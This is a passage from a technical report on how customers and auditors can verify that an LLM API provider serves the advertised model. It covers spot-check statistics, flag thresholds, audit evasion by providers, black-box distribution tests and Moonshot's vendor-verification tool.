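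By this measure, 256 LoRA steps changed the model about as much as one step of full fine-tuning. The smallest LoRA changes may have been too small to matter. Neighboring bf16 numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so if the distance refers to the final bf16 weights, one LoRA step can't have changed any weight of that size. The experiment used a learning rate of one millionth for both methods. Practitioners usually train LoRA at much higher rates, so a typical commercial LoRA fine-tune should be easier to detect than the ones tested here.

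Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, without using log-probabilities. They used prompts for which two candidates for the first token were nearly tied, so that a slight change in the weights could alter the output. They tested nine models with up to 9 billion weights.

Both experiments compare a service with its own earlier behavior. A verifier that compares a provider with a reference implementation also has to allow for differences in hardware. The log-probability experiment included noise from other requests, but it sampled only on machines with H100s, so it doesn't show whether a verifier could distinguish one step of fine-tuning from a change of GPU.

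Hidden states may contain enough information to recognize a fine-tune. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of two LoRA fine-tunes trained on different random subsets of data. The AUC was about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward on five architectures, after correction of an error that had put near-identical examples in both the training and test data. But the classifier had examples from both fine-tunes, while a verifier usually has only the advertised model and doesn't know what a secret fine-tune would look like.

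Text contains less information. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that closely related LoRA variants were difficult to tell apart by their outputs. *API-TAIL*'s text-only test had similar difficulty detecting an older release of the same size. When a provider used Qwen3.6-27B instead of Qwen3.8-27B for 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution in 33% of audits with short answers and 69% with longer ones. When the older model was served from its developer's own platform, the detection rate with longer answers fell to zero.

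Exact recomputation could close much of this gap. If the verifier can reproduce the provider's rounding bit for bit, as Cankaya did for several GPUs, it doesn't need a tolerance that could hide a fine-tune. It would then detect any change that alters a recorded bit.

### Small prompt edits and much larger models

The three prompts in TOPLOC's test all added instructions. A provider could also change one word or a date in an existing system prompt, and nobody has measured how many exponents would disagree after such an edit. Token-DiFR would probably be worse than a fingerprint at catching prompt changes, because an instruction to avoid one topic may leave the answer to an unrelated question unchanged even though it shifts the hidden states.

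There is some evidence that Token-DiFR responds to prompt differences. When Karvonen and colleagues tested it on public Llama services, two providers had high scores, probably in large part because they used an older chat template with a different system prompt. The scores alone could not distinguish this from a degraded model. *API-TAIL* does not detect hidden prompts, because its test is designed to treat a provider's default system prompt as legitimate.

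Nobody knows how these results carry over to the largest open models. Ong and colleagues tested dense models with up to 70 billion weights, and Karvonen and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion. Guo and colleagues left out swaps between mixture-of-experts models because the larger versions cost too much to run. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, has about a trillion weights, more than 30 times as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B. The results so far don't show whether size makes detection harder. In TOPLOC's tests, the 70-billion-weight Llama was only slightly noisier than the 8-billion-weight version, while Qwen3-30B-A3B was far noisier than the 8-billion-weight models in some honest setups and less noisy in another.

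## How many answers must be checked?

The token counts in Karvonen and colleagues' tests apply to a provider that cheats on every answer, but a provider can also cheat on only some. Replaying every answer would take a lot of computation, so a verifier usually checks a random sample.

### The spot-check formula

Suppose a share a of the provider's answers is false, meaning that the provider did not produce them with the advertised model and settings. If a check detects a false answer with probability d, checking one random answer exposes the provider with probability ad and misses with probability 1 − ad. The chance that N independent checks all miss is

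(1 − ad)ᴺ.

To keep this chance at η, the verifier needs N = log η / log(1 − ad) checks. Guo and colleagues take a = 0.1, d = 0.01 and η = 5%. Each check then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and

N = log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

When ad is small, N is close to 3/(ad), so halving either the share of false answers or the detection rate doubles the work:

| False answers | Detection rate per false answer | Checks for a 95% chance of at least one detection |
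|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 10% | 10% | 299 |
| 10% | 1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 1% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 300,000 |

The provider's total traffic does not appear in the formula. Three thousand random checks cover 0.3% of a million answers and 0.0003% of a billion, but the chance of catching the provider is the same if the same fraction of answers would fail a check. When traffic is low, the verifier does slightly better because it never checks the same answer twice. If a provider serves 10,000 answers and ten of them would fail, 3,000 checks have about a 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% chance of missing all ten, compared with the 5% the formula gives.

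The checks have to be independent, and it is easy to count ones that aren't. Each of Lim and Yong's proofs has a 1.9% chance of including a particular falsified piece of Llama 2, so an auditor needs 160 proofs for a 95% chance of including it. Their system can save work by packing twelve requests into one proof, but all twelve then share a single random selection of pieces. An auditor who counted them as twelve checks would stop after 14 proofs, which have only a 23% chance of including the falsified piece.

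### How many flags to tolerate

A check with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 10,000 of every million honest answers. If it also detects only 1% of false answers, it is useless, because honest and false answers fail equally often. A 1% detection rate helps only if the false positive rate is much lower. Guo and colleagues estimate a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000 for their own check, which measures how far the provider's logits are from the reference model's.

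Even at that rate, an auditor who made 3,000 checks a day and rejected a provider at the first flag would wrongly reject an honest one about once a month. Guo and colleagues therefore tolerate up to three flags a day and reject the provider at four. If each check raises a flag with probability f, the chance of rejection is

1 − Σ C(3000, k) fᵏ (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where C(3000, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 3,000 checks. An honest provider with f = 0.00001 expects 0.03 flags a day. Its daily risk of rejection is about 3 in 100 million, within the limit of 1 in 10 million that Guo and colleagues give.

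They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on 10% of requests and that each check has a 1% chance of detecting a false answer. The provider then receives an average of three flags a day, the most the rule tolerates, and the auditor rejects it on about 35% of days (they state at least 30%). Its chance of escaping rejection is about 5% over a week and about two in a million over a month. The lowest detection rate in their experiments, 1.3% for FP8 weights in Qwen3-32B, would raise the daily chance of rejection to about 55%.

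The protection for honest providers depends on the estimated false positive rate, which comes from a curve fitted beyond the data:

| True false positive rate | Expected flags in 3,000 checks | Daily chance of rejecting an honest provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.03 | 0.000003% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 35% |

Even if a few thousand honest requests raise no flags, the false-alarm rate could still be close to the one in the last row, at which the auditor rejects an honest provider as often as a cheating one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the auditor would have about a 9% chance of rejecting an honest provider within a year. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. If an unusual GPU causes them, they will come in groups, and one honest provider may exceed the limit day after day.

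Adding up the flags over a month would leave more room for error. In 90,000 checks, the honest provider would get 0.9 flags on average and the cheater about 90. A limit of 40 flags would easily separate the two, even if the true false positive rate were ten times the estimate. The auditor would need longer to judge a provider that cheats this sparingly, but one that cheats on every answer would reach the limit within days.

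### Committing before the challenge

If a provider can prepare its evidence after learning which answers the verifier has chosen, it will run the advertised model on only those answers. The provider therefore has to send its fingerprints, or a commitment to its records, with every answer. In a check that uses a sampling seed, the answer itself serves as the commitment, because the provider can't change tokens that the customer already has.

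A commitment does not prevent cheating if the provider can predict the challenge. Lim and Yong tested this with GPT-2. They falsified one intermediate result, which made two of 25 pieces invalid, and derived the random selection of pieces from the provider's own commitment. Checking ten pieces should have caught the falsification 65% of the time. But the simulated cheater could see which pieces its commitment selected and try slightly different commitments until the selection missed both invalid pieces. This took three attempts on average and 16 in the worst of 200 trials, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. When the challenge came from outside and the commitment stayed fixed, the falsification went undetected in 34% of 2,000 trials, as the formula predicts.

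The provider can also refuse to answer a challenge. In Guo and colleagues' system, the provider's own machine computes the result, so the provider might see a bad result before sending it. A provider that expects three flags in 3,000 checks can hide them by withholding about 0.1% of its proofs, which the auditor could mistake for ordinary server failures. The auditor therefore has to count a missing proof as a flag, or at least limit how many missing proofs it excuses. Lim and Yong leave the penalty for refusal to whoever runs the service.

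### Audit requests that look ordinary

If a provider recognizes audit requests, it can run the claimed model for those and a different one for everyone else. None of the checked answers will then be false, so no number of checks will expose the substitution. If it recognizes 90% of audit requests, the auditor needs ten times as many checks, or 30,000 instead of 3,000. A provider could identify an auditor by prompts from a well-known benchmark, a new account that sends only test questions, or unusual sampling settings.

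VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, addresses a similar problem. The same machines answer requests and verify other machines' work, and both jobs use the same message format so that a machine can't tell them apart and behave well on only one.

A verifier that checks real requests after the provider has answered them doesn't need to disguise test prompts as ordinary traffic. If the weights are public and the seed is logged, it can choose from all past traffic. But it needs access to customers' prompts, which may be private, whereas an auditor who writes its own prompts doesn't need to see anyone else's.

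### Providers that cheat rarely or only for some customers

Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. This is reasonable if the provider cheats to save money. If a cheaper model halves the cost of an answer, using it for 10% of requests saves 5% of the total cost, but using it for 0.1% saves only 0.05%.

The assumption fails for someone who wants to alter a few particular answers, for instance to recommend a product or insert a flaw into a customer's code. If 0.1% of answers are false and a check detects 1% of those, true detections are only about as common as false positives at the estimated false positive rate. More checks then help only if the auditor knows that rate precisely. If a single false answer could seriously harm a customer, that customer has to replay every important answer with a check that detects most false ones.

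Rare cheating increases the number of answers needed even more when the verifier pools scores across answers, as Token-DiFR does. If only a tenth of the tokens come from the cheaper model, the average score shifts by a tenth as much, and the verifier needs about 100 times as many tokens to distinguish the shift from noise. For an FP8 KV cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the requirement rises from 10,000 tokens to a million, or 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each. At a share of 1%, it rises to 100 million tokens, or 200,000 answers. Counting flagged answers takes about 30,000 checks at that share if the detection rate is 1%. These two figures involve different detection methods and different changes by the provider, so only their trends are comparable. The number of answers needed grows with 1/a² for averages and with 1/a for flags, where a is the share produced by the cheaper model.

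Even a large sample can miss selective cheating. Suppose a provider uses the cheaper model for only 1% of its customers. An auditor with a handful of accounts will probably not be among them, however many requests it sends. An affected customer can detect the cheating much more easily, because all of their answers come from the cheaper model. If each check has a 1% chance of catching the substitution, 299 checks give that customer a 95% chance of finding out. A large sample can also miss cheating that is limited to long prompts, certain languages or busy hours, so the auditor has to sample each of these groups separately.

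### How large the penalty must be

A small chance of detection can still deter a provider if the penalty is large enough. Lim and Yong give a condition for a provider that cares only about its expected profit. If an auditor checks a share c of answers, the penalty F for each detected one must satisfy

c × d × F > g,

where g is the gain from one false answer. With a detection rate of 1.9%, the penalty has to exceed 54 times the gain if the auditor checks every answer, and 537 times if it checks a tenth of them. Checking one answer in 100,000 with a detection rate of 1% requires a factor of ten million. If cheating saves a tenth of a cent per answer, that is a penalty of $10,000 for each detected answer.

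Honest providers pay some of these penalties too. At the smallest F that deters cheating, an honest provider loses an average of

c × f × F = g × f/d

per answer, where f is now the false positive rate. At f = 0.001% and d = 1%, this is a thousandth of what a cheater would save. If the two rates are equal, honesty costs as much in wrongful penalties as cheating would have saved.

### Spot checks in practice

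In May 2025, Prime Intellect reported on a training run, INTELLECT-2, that took its answers from GPUs contributed by strangers. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A worker downloads the latest weights and compares their checksum with the official one, because answers from corrupted weights could get it penalized.
2. It answers its assigned prompts and computes the TOPLOC fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU continues generating, so throughput falls by only about 1%.
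3. It uploads a file of answers, which triggers validation.
4. A trusted validator replays a random subset. It compares the fingerprints, looks for signs that a smaller model wrote the text, and checks that no answer stopped too early.
5. Accepted files go into training. For a rejected file, the worker receives a financial penalty and loses its place in the network.

Validation usually took less than a minute and was not the main delay. Sending new weights to all the workers took 14 minutes on average, and in the run with shorter answers, another 22 minutes passed before there were enough verified answers for a training step.

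Workers could still report false rewards. They ran the programs that the model had written, and the checks only required each reported reward to be within set bounds. A worker could therefore report a reward of 1 for a program that had failed, and TOPLOC would not detect this because the claimed model had generated the text.

Expelling a worker after one rejected file is also much stricter than tolerating three flags. If a validator wrongly rejected one file in 1,000, an honest worker would have a 63% chance of being expelled by its thousandth checked file. Jaghouar and colleagues do not give a rate of fraud or false rejection in their description of the validation. The closest published figure is the penalty count from Prime Intellect's later SYNTHETIC-2 run, but that count does not separate cheating from false alarms.

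Ambient's validators recompute one random token of an answer. Contrary to Ambient's claim, this checks the entire generation only if the operator cheated throughout. If the operator switched to a cheaper model for the last tenth of the answer, a single random token would fall in that part only 10% of the time.

Gonka's *FAQ* describes a more recent network whose operators deposit collateral and lose some of it for invalid answers. The evidence for these checks is recorded on Gonka's blockchain, while the computation runs on the operators' machines. An operator can lose collateral for invalid answers only once per epoch (about a day), so cheating again after a penalty puts no more collateral at risk until the next epoch. An operator can also take part without depositing collateral, with 20% of its normal weight in the distribution of rewards.

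### What checking costs the verifier

The cost of verification is the share of answers checked times the cost of a replay. Ong and colleagues' first version of *TOPLOC* claimed that checks were up to 100 times faster than generation, while the published version says only "significantly faster". On a busy server, Karvonen and colleagues' gain of three to five times is the safer assumption. As a share of the cost of generating all the answers, verification then costs:

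| Answers checked | Replay 3 to 5 times faster | Replay 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20–33% | 1% |
| 10% | 2–3.3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2–0.33% | 0.01% |

So even at the pessimistic speed, spot checks take little compute. But the verifier also has to keep the model's weights in GPU memory, and it needs the same amount of memory for them whether it checks ten answers a day or 10,000.

Wang and colleagues estimate that verification in VeriLLM takes about 1% as much work as inference, but their formula is hard to accept. It sets the ratio of verification work to inference work equal to the prompt's share of all tokens, which would be 80% for a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, whereas their measured times for those lengths give 2.6%. Each additional verifier who repeats the work adds to the total.

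If each audit requires a proof from the provider, 3,000 audits a day stay within Guo and colleagues' limit of one proof per 100,000 requests only if the provider serves at least 300 million requests a day. A provider serving a million requests a day would have to produce proofs for 0.3% of them. Each proof takes at least 400 times as long as the original inference, so the proofs would take at least 1.2 times as long as all the day's inference. The required number of checks does not shrink with traffic, so a small provider would have to spread them over weeks or accept a weaker guarantee.

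The provider also has to keep records for every answer until the auditor can no longer ask for them. Guo and colleagues estimate that these records take up 1 kilobyte per token for the largest open models, so a million answers of 500 tokens would need 500 gigabytes. Their auditor asks for a proof as soon as an answer arrives, so the provider can delete most records soon afterwards. TOPLOC's fingerprints for the same answers would take up about 4 gigabytes, so it is practical to keep them for months and check old answers when a customer complains.

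## What can a customer check without the provider's help?

Most of the checks described so far need something from the provider, such as fingerprints, log-probabilities or an agreed sampling seed. A customer who gets only text can still request greedy answers (temperature zero), which anyone with the public weights and a GPU can check without a seed.

### Replaying greedy answers

The customer sends ordinary prompts at temperature zero, replays each answer on the reference model and computes the Token-DiFR score. Without sampling noise, this score is the gap between the reference model's highest logit and its logit for the returned token. Comparing whole answers word for word would not work even at temperature zero, as Cai and colleagues also found.

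Karvonen and colleagues tried the greedy audit in November 2025 on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran the model themselves in bf16, with FP8 weights, with an FP8 KV cache and with 4-bit weights. For each configuration, they generated up to 500 tokens per prompt on 2,000 prompts and used the mean score as a reference. They then sent the same prompts to the services and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. The answers from one service would cost a dollar or two at the price they consider typical, a few dollars per million tokens.

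| Service | Mean score | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Between bf16 and the FP8 KV cache | Close to bf16, as advertised |
| SiliconFlow | Near FP8 weights | FP8 weights, as advertised |
| Cerebras, DeepInfra | Higher | Partly an older chat template |
| Hyperbolic | Higher | Unknown |

Karvonen and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test. All four baselines came from one serving engine, vLLM, while Groq and Cerebras run models on chips they designed themselves. Some of Cerebras's score could therefore be noise from different hardware, which can occur even when a provider runs the model it claims, though Groq's low score suggests that such hardware need not add much.

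### Why a high score is not proof of fraud

The older chat template at Cerebras and DeepInfra contains a different system prompt, which shifts the logits even if the weights are correct. Karvonen and colleagues found the older template by inspecting the services manually, but they did not measure how much of the difference in scores it caused. A customer could find out by replaying the same answers with that template. The template would explain the difference if the scores dropped to the bf16 level, but if they stayed high, there would have to be another cause.

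*API-TAIL* briefly probed 36 services for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B by comparing the first 16 tokens of answers at temperatures 0 and 1, and six appeared to ignore the temperature setting. A greedy audit would give such a service high scores for tokens that the correct model had sampled at random. Converting the answer back into tokens can also add errors, because the tokenizer may split the text differently from the way the model generated it.

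A low score is also limited evidence, because the provider sees the temperature of every request and can run the advertised model at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else. Karvonen and colleagues expect greedy (temperature-zero) audits to catch honest mistakes, such as a wrong template, but not selective cheating. Since production traffic typically uses nonzero temperatures, customers can infer little from a clean greedy audit about the answers most of them receive.

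### Comparing answers at normal temperatures

At a normal temperature, an answer is one random draw from many possible ones. Without the seed, the customer can only test whether the service's answers have the right distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this in 2024. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from the service and several from the reference weights. The similarity k of two answers is the share of positions where they have the same character. The test combines these similarities into the maximum mean discrepancy:

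MMD² = (mean k within the service's answers) + (mean k within the reference answers) − 2 × (mean k between the two groups).

If two answers from the same source agree at 40% of positions on average, and two from different sources agree at 30%, the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. The result averages zero when both sources have the same distribution.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (the share of altered services it flags) was 77.4% across a range of changes to the model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 services for four Llama models gave answers with a different distribution from those of Meta's released weights.

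A provider might recognize an audit of this kind from its unusual queries. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this problem by requesting only one answer to each prompt and using prompts from ordinary conversations. The customer does the rest of the work locally:

1. Generate many answers to the same prompt, typically 100, with the reference model.
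2. Score every answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The reference model's first choice at a position has rank 1 and contributes 0, while its 20th choice contributes 3.0.
3. Calculate r, the share of reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.

If the service runs the right model with the right settings, r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A model that often picks tokens the reference ranks low pushes r toward 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the sorted values from n prompts are from an even spread:

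ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

For three prompts, values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a test statistic of 0.03, while 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.41. Zhu and colleagues reject the provider's claim if a statistic at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time with the right model. In their tests, this method had more statistical power than Gao and colleagues' method for the same number of requests. However, the customer has to generate the reference answers on their own GPU. An audit with 200 prompts requires 20,000 reference answers, whereas a seeded check would replay each of the 200 answers once.

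### Asking for random numbers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favor different answers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53. The full test asks ten such questions, on topics such as numbers, letters, colors and cities, in each of four languages, which gives 40 sets of one-word answers per model. Collecting them from 165 models cost $34.44 in total.

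The test compares two sets of answers by their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one service always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is 0.31. The divergence, averaged over the questions, had a median of 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

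Bruckner's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common) was 7.3% with all 40 sets of answers and 10.6% with eight sets, or about 120 questions. These rates come from comparing a model with itself on the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

In 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, the two services were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. This comparison does not support Bruckner's claim that these services differ more than two distinct models typically do. For example, the distance between GPT-4 at Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 at OpenAI was 0.39, below the median of 0.46 for different models. Bruckner lists innocent explanations for such differences, including updated weights and permitted quantization.

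This test doesn't require the model's weights. The customer can collect the reference answers from the developer's own service, so the test also works for closed models that resellers offer. However, it doesn't cover models that always reason before they answer, because their one-word answers don't come directly from a single step of the model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes IRIS, which uses similar questions to catch a provider that substitutes another model on only some requests. A classifier learns what random strings several known models produce, and an answer counts as a "tell" if it is unusual for the advertised model. Suppose 2% of honest answers and 60% of a substitute's answers are tells. If 20 of 80 answers (25%) are tells, the substitute's estimated share is

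(0.25 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02) = 40%.

With 80 questions, IRIS had a mean power of 85% against a provider that replaced 30% of the answers, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. This mean covers only 218 of the 272 model pairs. The models in the other 54 pairs were hard to tell apart, in some cases because they are closely related. If IRIS detected no substitutions in those pairs, its mean power over all 272 would be 68%.

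The false positive rate applies only when the reference answers and the new honest answers come from the same service. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, which the paper attributes to real differences in quantization and kernels. A customer who used one provider as the reference for another might therefore flag a service just because it runs a different kernel.

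A provider could also recognize repeated requests for random answers and send them to the advertised model. Bruckner suggests rewording the requests for each audit but has not yet tested whether rewording changes the distribution of answers.

### Tolerating honest settings

*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, tries to ignore the settings that an honest provider might choose. The customer runs each returned answer through the advertised model and calculates how surprising its tokens are, compared with what the model would expect of its own samples:

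z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is −log of the returned token's probability, while Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that quantity when the token is sampled from the claimed model. Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. An answer from that model contains three of the less likely tokens on average, and exactly three gives a z of 0. An answer with eight of them has a z of 3.04.

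The test then uses the single temperature that brings the sum of the z-scores across the whole set of answers closest to zero. This removes much of the effect of unknown sampling settings, because they shift all the answers together. If a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, individual answers will still have high scores, and the test counts those above 3.

The customer sets the limit for this count by simulating audits of the correct model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the customer finds the count that 95% of the simulated audits stay at or below, then uses the largest of these counts as the limit. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven of 200.

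Each audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a local GPU. On 26 services with no sign of unusual settings, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a model from another family wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it in at least 99% of audits. The detection rate was 73 to 100% for a smaller or mixture-of-experts relative of the advertised model, and the previous release was even harder to detect.

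The result depends heavily on the set of configurations the customer treats as legitimate. If the set had left out configurations that penalize repeated words, the test would have flagged the developer's own service for Qwen3.8-27B in 27% of audits with short answers. The set also includes one default system prompt, but this does not cover every hidden prompt. One Qwen service adds its own system prompt, as its documentation states, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

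*API-TAIL* also tried the tests from Gao et al. and Zhu et al. on short answers, with limits that tolerate the same legitimate configurations. Neither test caught a substitute model that wrote 10% of the answers to 200 requests. Both tests did better elsewhere, but those results assume that the customer knows the provider's sampling settings. Here the limits had to allow for several possible temperatures, which probably made them too loose to catch anything. *API-TAIL*'s own method had zero power in three of four settings when it used a fixed temperature.

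### What text misses about 8-bit models

None of these tests reliably detects mild quantization. *API-TAIL* is designed to accept FP8 and 4-bit integer weights as legitimate. It does not count 4-bit floating-point weights as legitimate, but services using them still nearly always passed on short answers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Zhu and colleagues' test could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals. Token-DiFR does so within a few thousand tokens.

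Cai and colleagues independently compared audit methods. Classifiers were about 50% accurate at recognizing FP8 and 8-bit integer copies of a model from their text, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test had little statistical power. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many providers don't return them. Cai and colleagues also consider trusted hardware, but the provider would have to install it.

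The seed makes a large difference because, without it, small changes to a model take many draws to detect. Suppose the original model picks token A with probability 50% at some position, and the 8-bit copy picks it with probability 52%. A customer without the seed has to notice that A appears slightly too often. The standard error of A's share over n draws is 0.5/√n, so it takes 2,500 draws for the difference to equal two standard errors.

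With a shared seed and Gumbel-max sampling, the two models choose different tokens in 2% of draws, so about 150 draws give a 95% chance of at least one mismatch. If the difference in probability were half as large, the customer would need four times as many draws without the seed but only twice as many with it. Rounding also causes some mismatches even when the provider runs the claimed model, so the real advantage of sharing the seed is smaller.

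This kind of test is less sensitive, but the customer can run it at normal temperatures without asking the provider for anything. It can often detect that the provider has substituted a different model, which is also the substitution most likely to lower the quality of the answers.

### Moonshot's test for vendors

The developer of an open model can also check the services that host it. Moonshot AI's first tool for Kimi K2 compared how vendors called external tools, and Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) extended it to the reasoning version. The present tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, came out with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI lists six parts:

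- a check that the service enforces the prescribed sampling settings
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of the software that handles images
- MMMU Pro, which tests how the service prepares varied images for the model
- AIME2025, a mathematics test with long answers, which can reveal cache bugs and damage from quantization that short tests miss
- the tool-call test
- SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, which Moonshot has not released because it needs a special isolated environment

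A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to models for testing, works with the developers of serving engines to fix bugs, and says it will publish vendors' results on a public leaderboard.

Benchmarks show whether a service performs well, but they are an imprecise way to check which model it runs. Moonshot's own service scores 98.4% on AIME2025, averaged over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems. With 960 attempts, the score has a standard error of up to 0.4 percentage points. A vendor would have to score about 1.1 points lower before the difference was clearly more than chance, and a mildly quantized copy might lose less than that. The questions are also public, so a dishonest vendor could recognize them.

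The check on sampling settings prevents a common cause of poor answers, but it also stops a customer from running a greedy audit on a vendor that complies. Moonshot's service enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes how the tool sends other values and requires vendors to reject them. To replay a compliant vendor's answers with Token-DiFR, the customer would need the sampling seed.

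### What a provider would have to disclose

For an open model, four disclosures would let a customer replay answers at any temperature:

- A sampling seed for each request. If only auditors send seeds, a provider can recognize them, so every request should have one.
- The sampling code, including how it turns the seed into noise. The code in vLLM is public and uses a separate random generator for each request. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a provider with its own sampler could offer a standard one as an option, but it could then run the correct model only for customers who chose that option.
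- The exact chat template, with any system prompt, so that the replay uses the same input as the service.
- The precision of the weights and the KV cache. SiliconFlow's score near the FP8 yardstick was unremarkable because the service advertised FP8. The same score from a service that advertised bf16 would be a reason to suspect quantization.

A customer who knew the provider's GPU type and serving software could also set a tighter threshold. For a closed model, they would still need a proof from the provider.
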